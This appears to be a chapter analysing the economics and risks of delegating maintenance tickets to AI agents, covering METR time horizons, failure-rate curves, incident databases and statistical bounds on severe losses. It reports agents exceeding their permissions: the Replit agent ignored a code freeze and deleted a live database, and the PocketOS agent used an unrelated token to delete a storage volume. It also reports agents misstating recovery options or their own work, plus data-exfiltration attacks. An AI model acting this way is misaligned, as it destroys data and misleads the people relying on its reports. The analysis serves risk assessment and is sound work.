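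A backup can't reverse a payment, but a spending cap can limit the loss. If the agent can pay out at most $5,000 in a run, the break-even rate for such a loss is 1 in 100 runs. But an agent that repeated the same mistake in 100 runs could still lose $500,000, so the firm also needs a daily cap. Larger legitimate payments then have to wait for staff.

Narrow permissions should cost little, but they are awkward to use in practice. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked software tests that the agent needed to run, while others left valuable files exposed. Users who kept getting requests to run commands outside the sandbox often turned it off. Blocking particular commands is also unreliable, because an agent that can't use the standard delete command can delete the file from a Python script. Restricting which files the agent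 can change is safer for the firm.

### What a backup cannot restore

Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to fix and 31% were easy to fix. These figures probably overstate how often damage is permanent, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute. Some users had no backup, but a backup would not have helped with the 17% of harmful cases that were leaks of secrets. A firm can replace a leaked password, but it can't make leaked customer records private again.

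Suppose 17% of the firm's severe losses were leaks that cost the full $500,000, and backups cut the cost of the rest to $20,000. The average severe loss would be about $102,000, which gives a break-even rate of about 1 in 2,000. Leaks would account for 84% of the expected loss, so the firm would gain little by improving its backups further.

An agent can leak private data only if it can read the data and send it somewhere, and the firm can restrict either ability. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule under which an agent that has read any data needs approval before it contacts a destination the firm has not already approved. They applied the rule to records of earlier runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. It would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule that required approval before any change would have paused 18. It would have added only nine approval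 requests across 1,209 normal runs. The rule would have caught the 11 extra attacks only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

Emails and payments leave the firm's systems, and Yan notes that restoring a snapshot of those systems can't unsend an email. Yan suggests following a mistaken action with one that offsets it, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent should not have started. To recover a payment, the firm would have to ask the recipient or the bank to return the money, and they might refuse. Holding each payment for an hour before sending it would give staff time to cancel it if they notice the mistake.

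The firm can identify many irreversible actions before the agent starts. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that the share of a task's actions that can be reversed depends on the tools available, so it is known in advance. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools and labelled 62% as having no outside effect and 21% as irreversible. These figures are rough, since one of them later reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI suggestions and agreed exactly with only about half. In Anthropic's data, though, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. An agent may therefore have many dangerous tools that it rarely uses, and the firm could remove those without losing much.

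Physical harm is the hardest kind of loss to undo. A firm whose agent controls machinery can limit where the machinery moves and how fast, but it can't reverse a worker's injury the way it might restore lost data from a backup. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable even if it can be partly remedied afterwards, and argues that it often makes sense to pay in advance to avoid the risk of such losses.

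## How does reliability fall as tasks get longer?

AI agents complete long tasks less often than short ones. Researchers have measured this fairly well for tasks that agents complete about half the time. But firms mostly want to delegate tasks that an agent almost always completes, and estimates for those tasks vary widely. Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The longest task it completes 99% of the time might take a person 23 minutes or only 84 seconds, depending on the assumed curve of success rate against task length. Agents also do much worse on real work than on benchmarks, and none of these success rates measure severe losses.

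### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It usually sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. METR then runs an agent six times on each task, scores the results automatically, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

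The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in half an hour. The people METR times are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. A firm placing its own tasks on this scale should therefore estimate how long a newcomer would need, which may be much longer than its regular engineer takes.

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This helps firms with recurring tickets, because they can use a few trial runs to find the kinds the agent can't do at all. Trial runs are less useful for finding the kinds it can do reliably,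 because an agent with a 90% success rate would still complete six runs without a failure more than half the time.

### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, the best agents were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

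*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

An 80% horizon is much shorter than a 50% horizon. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If the same ratio held today, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under seven hours.

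The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

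Agents do less well when a task needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. One likely reason agents do worse on tasks that need judgement is that developers can train a model by trial and error more easily when a computer can check the answer than when success is vague or slow to appear.

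Maintenance tickets combine work that a program can check, such as freeing disk space, with work that takes judgement, such as deciding whether anybody still needs the files in a large directory.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

A 50% horizon is of little direct use to a firm with 10,000 tickets a year, because the firm would never delegate tickets that the agent fails half the time. METR gives several reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on choices of method and on faulty tasks. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a bug, a perfect agent would score only 99%.

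METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace. This is a reasonable basis for estimating how fast the 99% horizon grows, but estimating its current length requires extending a curve well beyond the data.

### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest such curve. It uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord assumed that this rate stays the same throughout a task, as it does for a radioactive atom that may decay at any moment. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then:

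0.5<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks completes 81% of two-hour tasks. If *T* is the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time (its 50% horizon), the horizon for a success rate *q* is *T* × ln(*q*) ÷ ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

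We would expect a constant hazard if a task were a long chain of steps and failing at any step ruined the attempt. It would mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. Ord found that a constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 0.25 times the 50% horizon, not far from the predicted 0.32.

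People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors, and also that the average might mix people of different ability.

### A falling chance of failing

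Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. It adds a shape value, *k*, which allows the hazard rate to change. The chance of completing a task becomes:

0.5<sup>(*t*/*T*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant. When it is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. When it is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next.

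Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model and for humans. It was about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value.

This led Ord to accept, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that the hazard probably isn't constant. Every model's shape was significantly below 1, which persuaded Ord. The better fit alone would not have been convincing, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits better. Ord describes the values for agents as clustering around 0.6, the low end of Hamilton's range.

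If the hazard falls during a task, agents are better at very long tasks than Ord first estimated, and worse at short ones. An agent with a 27-hour horizon completes half of 27-hour tasks. Under a Weibull curve with shape 0.6, it would complete 35% of 54-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard, and 91% of one-hour tasks instead of 97%. If a 27-hour task were 27 separate one-hour tasks, an agent with a 91% chance of completing each one would complete all 27 only 7.5% of the time, rather than half the time. The Weibull curve therefore implies that long tasks are different from chains of short ones.

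The average hazard may fall in long tasks because agents recover from many of their errors. But Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Agents would fail most of the long, hard tasks, so their successes on long tasks would come mainly from the easy ones, and the average hazard would fall even if it stayed constant within each task. The difference matters when a firm already knows how hard a ticket is. If the hazard falls within each task, an hour of good work is a reason to expect a good second hour. If it falls only because tasks are mixed, that hour only shows that the ticket was probably easy, which the firm already knew. METR's success rates can't show which explanation is right, because they compare tasks of different lengths and don't record when in a run an agent went wrong.

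### The 99% horizon of an agent with a 27-hour horizon

METR's own curve is called log-logistic, and Hamilton compared it with the Weibull. Each fitted better for seven models, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured METR's. The two are almost identical for success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the useful data lies. For very high success rates, they give quite different answers. Here is what several curves would imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours:

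| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Log-logistic, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 80% to 50% horizon | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 97 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 68 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 2 seconds |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. Ord reports a larger gap on METR's data, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

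The 84-second figure is especially doubtful. Hamilton fitted the shape to earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.5, and a model with a 27-hour horizon may not have the same one. The curve also implies that skilled professionals, with a shape of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, have a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. People are obviously more reliable than that, so the human curve, at least, must stop being accurate at some point as tasks get shorter.

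In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. If an agent's success rate stays close to 99% across that range, a tiny change in its ability could move its 99% horizon from two minutes to 30.

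Estimating the success rate at the length of the firm's own tickets is therefore more useful. If a ticket would take a newcomer an hour, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail about 250 of the firm's 10,000 annual tickets under a constant hazard, 360 under the log-logistic curve and 910 under a Weibull with shape 0.6. The firm could find out which estimate is closest by running the agent on a few hundred tickets.

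If the trend continues, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the failure rate on a short task of fixed length would fall tenfold in a year, assuming a constant hazard. Ord originally estimated about two years because the doubling time was then seven months. With a Weibull shape of 0.6 and the 3.6-month doubling time, the same improvement would take about 20 months.

### Benchmarks and real work

These figures all come from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI has also estimated how often coding agents finish its researchers' own tasks without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the results, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes. The last column of this table shows what a 27-hour horizon would imply for tasks in the middle of each range, under a Weibull with shape 0.6 and under a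 constant hazard:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied by a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 83% to 93% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 75% to 86% |

OpenAI's agents may not have had a horizon of exactly 27 hours, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The success rate also fell more slowly with length than a constant hazard would predict. At a constant hazard, agents that complete 46% of three-hour tasks would complete only 21% of six-hour tasks, but OpenAI's figure for the longer range is 35%. The hazard could fall during a task, or researchers could be delegating long tasks only when the tasks look suitable.

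The type of work affected the success rate more than its length did. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. A firm that averaged over all its tickets could easily miss this difference.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure capability alone. An agent can also need help and still succeed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. For a firm that wants to save staff time, a ticket that needs one short answer from an engineer is much better than one the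 engineer has to redo.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its leading models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Agents have begun to automate parts of the work, but people remain involved.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam's comparison implies an 80% horizon for real tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores to METR's scale gives the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks because a computer has to be able to score them, and that the gap is growing.

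The short horizon at OpenAI is believable, since a Weibull curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives an 80% horizon of about ten minutes, close to Naam's 12. The factor of 133 is less fair to METR, because the 26.7 hours is someone's extrapolation at 80% success, while METR's measured 27 hours is at 50%. The table of curves above puts the corresponding 80% horizon at four to nine hours, which is still roughly 20 to 45 times the 12 minutes for OpenAI. Naam's comparison for the same models gives similar factors, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

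METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's job. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. When METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real software issues, the agent passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but none of the 15 changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge as it stood.

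Naam also responds to the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which could make agents look worse at OpenAI than on a benchmark, where people have usually completed the tasks first. Impossible tasks still matter to a firm deciding what to delegate, because each one uses up a run, and an agent that forces a "solution" may do more harm than one that gives up.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. METR's horizons are good evidence that agents are improving quickly, but a firm that wants to predict its own success rate would do better to test the agent on a sample of past tickets and have engineers check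 the results.

### When trying again is cheap

A low success rate need not be expensive. If each run costs *c* and succeeds with chance *q*, the firm needs 1/*q* runs on average to get one success, so:

cost per success = *c* ÷ *q*

A cheap model that fails often can be better value than an expensive one that rarely fails. For example, an agent that costs $2 a run and succeeds half the time costs $4 per success, while one that costs $5 a run and succeeds 90% of the time costs $5.56 per success.

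The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. GPT-5's results show that this assumption can be very wrong. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tickets, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its overall success rate is 50%. If attempts were independent, five tries would complete 97% of the tickets. They would actually complete only 66%, because retrying doesn't help with the tickets the agent always fails. The cost per success would be about $8 instead of $4. The firm should therefore limit the number of attempts and pass the remaining tickets to staff.

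Runs can also be expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 for the heaviest users.

When an agent fails late in a long task, it may have to redo all the earlier work. Splitting the task into pieces reduces this waste. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a constant hazard would need two full attempts on average to finish a 27-hour task, or up to 54 hours' worth of work. If the firm could divide the task into 27 one-hour pieces, check each one and repeat only those that failed, the agent would need fewer than 28 hours' worth on average. But METR chooses long tasks that nobody can easily split, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem, and some real work is also hard to split.

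Retries also depend on somebody noticing the failure. Suppose the firm's checks miss a fifth of failed runs, and each missed failure later costs $80 to fix. With a 50% success rate, one bad result gets through for every five good ones, which adds $16 to the cost of each success, raising it from $4 to $20. METR's 2025 experiment shows how checks can miss failures. A firm that repeated each run until the tests passed would have collected changes that still needed work from an engineer.

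Finally, the formula assumes that failures do no harm. If each run has a chance *p* of a severe loss of size *L*, and if a share *u* of failures goes unnoticed at a cost of *w* each, the full cost is:

cost per success = (*c* + *pL* + (1 − *q*)*uw*) ÷ *q*

In the running example, the expected loss *pL* is $10 per run, so the cost per success is ($2 + $10 + $8) ÷ 0.5 = $40, ten times what the simple formula gives. Running the agent accounts for only $4 of that, so cheaper models would hardly reduce the total. A sandbox for the early attempts or better tests could reduce it a lot.

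### What success rates leave out

METR's score for a run depends only on whether the agent completed the task, so it doesn't show whether a run, failed or successful, caused a severe loss. A firm could try to estimate its severe-loss rate from the success rate by guessing what share of failures are severe. On one-hour tickets, the agent with a 27-hour horizon fails about 2.5% of the time under a constant hazard and 9% under a Weibull with shape 0.6. For the severe-loss rate to be 1 in 50,000 runs, about one failure in 1,300 would have to be severe under the constant hazard and one in 4,600 under the Weibull, even if successful runs caused no damage. The success curves provide no evidence for either share, so the firm would need different data to estimate the severe-loss rate directly.

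They don't show how the risk of a severe loss changes with the length of a task, either. If that risk is the same in every hour of work, an eight-hour job is about eight times as likely to cause a severe loss as a one-hour job. It also saves roughly eight times as much, so the case for delegating it is about equally strong. But if severe losses tend to come late in long runs, as many of the unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' data did, longer jobs would be worse value than short ones, even for an agent that completes both equally often.

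## How often do severe losses happen, and can the rate be known?

Nobody knows how often AI agents cause severe losses. Several accidents have been described in detail, but nobody has counted the runs that went well, so the rate can't be calculated from them. A firm's own records are usually too short to help. After a year of 10,000 runs without an accident, the firm in the running example could say only that its rate is probably below 1 in 3,300, and it needs a rate below 1 in 10,000 to break even. Quicker methods of estimating the rate exist, but each relies on an assumption that a model update or a new use of the agent can make false. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because a few enormous losses may make up most of the expected cost.

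### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes software from a user's instructions. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands anyway that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

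The agent could do this because it had direct access to the live database. Lemkin had not realised that Replit used a single database for previews, testing and real data. The code freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the platform did not enforce it. Zhong and colleagues found that agents had failed to follow such instructions in 56 of their 290 reports. In 28 of those, the software had shortened a long session and removed the instruction from the text given to the model.

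After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data, as Fortune reported. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that covered database changes. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the app was a demo, though it held real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of his time. The loss could easily have been permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent and given up.

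### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the command. In nine seconds, this deleted the live database and its ordinary backups, which were stored on the same volume.

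Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway offered narrower tokens but its set-up process did not make clear which one to choose. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once.

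Accounts disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane's post places it on a Friday, the day after an announcement on 23 April, so on 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies 25 April at one point, but that was the day Crane wrote the post.

The accounts also differ on how much data survived. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old and that Railway could not say whether it could recover more. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Crane and Railway's chief executive both later said publicly that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact. Leib dates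 that contact to the Sunday, so Techzine's account appears to describe the period before the recovery. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) says only that Railway found "a more recent backup", so a small gap may have remained, although Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back.

PocketOS ultimately lost about two days of data rather than three months. The loss also disrupted rental companies, which had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were. Crane spent the weekend rebuilding bookings from payment histories and emails. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's includes a dollar figure for the harm.

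### Later cases in 2026

Recovery was worse in some later cases. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

In October, the Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge* lost its finished season a few weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relies on a newspaper's unnamed sources, who said an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the season. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to re-edit all of it from raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both explanations could be true, since a person presumably gave the agent its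 access.

### Losses from people and ordinary software

Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another Railway customer made much the same mistake by hand. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting one of two conflicting storage volumes with the same command, then realising that it held the live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread closed automatically with no further replies. PocketOS got its data back after a post that millions of people saw, so publicity may affect how much a victim recovers as well as whether anyone hears about the loss.

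Larger companies have made similar mistakes. In January 2017, an engineer at the software-hosting company GitLab, working late to repair a standby copy of the main database, deleted files on the main database instead. GitLab then found that its regular backups had not been working. It recovered from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier, but lost what users had added since.

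Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in August 2012, over 900 times the severe loss in the running example. Its technicians had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. New orders triggered an obsolete function still on the eighth server, which then sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. Outside investors had to rescue the firm within days.

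Losses of this size happened before AI agents, and from the same causes, such as broad permissions, confusion between test and live systems, and unchecked backups. But we can't tell from these cases whether agents are more dangerous than people, because nobody knows how many database repairs either agents or engineers complete safely.

### What incident databases can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and similar systems. Of these, 92 were failures that no attacker provoked, and 87 of the 92 did real harm. The registry is good evidence that such failures happen and of how they happen. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) also reports 547 confirmed failures of coding agents, the most serious of which arose during ordinary tasks rather than misuse.

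Kumar and colleagues say that the counts in their registry don't estimate how common failures are, because the registry samples published reports rather than agent runs. They report that among records where a generative AI system acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those where a person had to approve important actions. This difference doesn't show that approval prevents most harm, because only two of the 25 records with approval came from real attacks or accidents, and both involved harm. The rest were mainly weaknesses that researchers had found and reported before anybody got hurt.

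An accident also has to pass six hurdles before it enters a database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the accidents that reached each hurdle passed it, fewer than 2% of all accidents would enter the database. Dramatic and unusual accidents with vocal, English-speaking victims are the most likely to be included.

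Losses caused by AI agents can be hard to notice, reconstruct and attribute. In 68% of Zhong and colleagues' reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article by Li, an actuary, describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, and notes that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. People can also blame an agent wrongly. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, siriuswitje (2026) accused Railway's agent of replacing a volume full of data, but Railway's staff found the data still there and traced the fault to an earlier outage.

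Some incident databases rely on the news, so their counts depend on what the news covers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) argues that incident data usually reflects how people report more than how often things go wrong. One prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database, a large public collection, described looking for more articles about an incident until the articles became repetitive or time ran out. Changes in the counts over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that growing public interest in AI produces more reports, while growing familiarity makes each accident less newsworthy. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

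Entries can also be wrong about the size of the loss. OECD's automatically written summary *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to permanent data loss, though Lemkin recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* doesn't mention the recovery in that case either. An estimate of the typical loss based on these summaries would be too high, even though the databases miss most losses.

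A count of known cases is little help in estimating the rate. Suppose that 50 severe losses become public in a year, that agents complete between 100 million and 10 billion comparable runs in that time, and that between one in ten and one in 10,000 severe losses become public. The rate could then be anywhere from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 200. The firm's break-even rate of 1 in 10,000 is well inside that range. These inputs are invented, but no good data exists to narrow them much.

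Mandatory reporting would help establish the number of accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A wiped database at a small company may not qualify, though, and calculating a rate would still require someone to count how many times agents were run.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. It looked for problems that made a developer object, so it would have missed damage that nobody noticed. Such problems became less common overall, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking explicit constraints or misreporting their own work. Even if no session had contained a severe loss, the study could have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 6,900 sessions.

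### The rule of three

That last figure comes from the rule of three, which statisticians use to bound the rate of an event that has not yet happened. If the chance of a severe loss is *p* per run and runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. At any higher rate, *n* clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

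| Clean runs | Years in the running example | Rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 150,000 | 15 | 1 in 50,000 |

The firm would need three years without a severe loss to show that delegation breaks even, and 15 to show that its agent is as good as the running example assumes. It probably wouldn't go 15 years without one, because even an agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 50,000 has only a 5% chance of completing the required 150,000 runs without a severe loss. If it had exactly one severe loss, the firm would need about 237,000 runs in total to support the same claim, which would take nearly 24 years.

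No firm will use the same agent for that long. If the firm's supplier replaces the model every six months, each version completes 5,000 tickets, and a clean record shows only that its rate of severe losses is below about 1 in 1,700. The firm could combine the versions' records, but only by assuming that an update never makes the agent more dangerous.

The rule also treats each run as an independent test. If severe losses come from faulty updates that affect many runs at once, a year of 10,000 runs with no faulty update is closer to one test than to 10,000.

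A firm can make a good decision with less than 95% confidence. Suppose it thinks its agent is equally likely to be either of the two from the discussion of learning, the good one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 or the bad one with a rate of 1 in 5,000. The good agent has a 90% chance of a clean year and the bad one a 14% chance. After one clean year, the firm should be 87% confident that it has the good agent, and its expected gain from another year is about $326,000. One year of data is useful because the firm began with only two possibilities. If it had considered every rate from zero to one equally likely, its average estimate after the same clean year would be almost exactly 1 in 10,000, and it would expect to do no better than break even.

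### Pooling runs across firms

Fifteen firms like the one in the running example would complete 150,000 runs in a year. If none had a severe loss, their combined records could provide as much evidence about the loss rate as one firm would collect in 15 years. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* similarly recommends that researchers work with firms' own audit records as well as public databases.

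Pooling gives an average, which may not apply to a particular firm. Suppose 14 of the firms limit their agents' permissions carefully and have a rate of 1 in 500,000, while the fifteenth leaves powerful tokens where its agents can find them and has a rate of 1 in 5,000. The fifteenth firm should expect to lose $500,000 a year, even though the average rate of about 1 in 66,000 looks safe. PocketOS would have been in a similar position if pooled with Cursor users whose tokens could not delete anything. Losses may also cluster within projects, in which case the pool provides less information than the same number of independent runs would.

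Model updates and changes of use make it harder to estimate the rate of severe losses from pooled runs. Firms switch models at different times, so a year of pooled runs may cover many versions. Restricting the pool to one version and one kind of work solves that problem but loses much of the extra data. Whoever runs the pool also needs to know which runs caused damage, and a model's supplier can count runs without learning what happened afterwards. Railway, a cloud hosting company, could see that a program had deleted a storage volume, but the command looked the same as an intentional one.

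### Counting near misses

A near miss is a dangerous action that something stops before it does damage. Near misses are more common than severe losses, so a firm can estimate their rate sooner. Suppose the agent attempts a dangerous action in 1 out of 500 runs, and the firm's controls stop all but 1 in 100 of these. Severe losses then happen in 1 out of 50,000 runs.

In a typical year, the firm would log about 20 dangerous attempts, enough to estimate their rate to within a factor of two. But if the controls stopped all 20, the rule of three would show only that they let through less than 3/20, or 15%, of such attempts. Multiplying 15% by the attempt rate of 1 in 500 gives an upper limit of about 1 in 3,300, the same limit the firm already had from a year without a severe loss. Counting near misses therefore does not lower that limit unless the firm can find out separately how well its controls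 work.

A firm can estimate how often its controls miss dangerous commands by planting harmless imitations of them. If the controls stopped 300 out of 300, the firm could be 95% confident that they let through less than 1% of such commands, provided the planted commands were as hard to recognise as real ones. A model update could break this assumption even if it improved the agent. The updated agent might make fewer obvious mistakes, so the firm would see fewer near misses, but the remaining mistakes might be subtler and more likely to get past the controls. A new type of ticket could also break the assumption.

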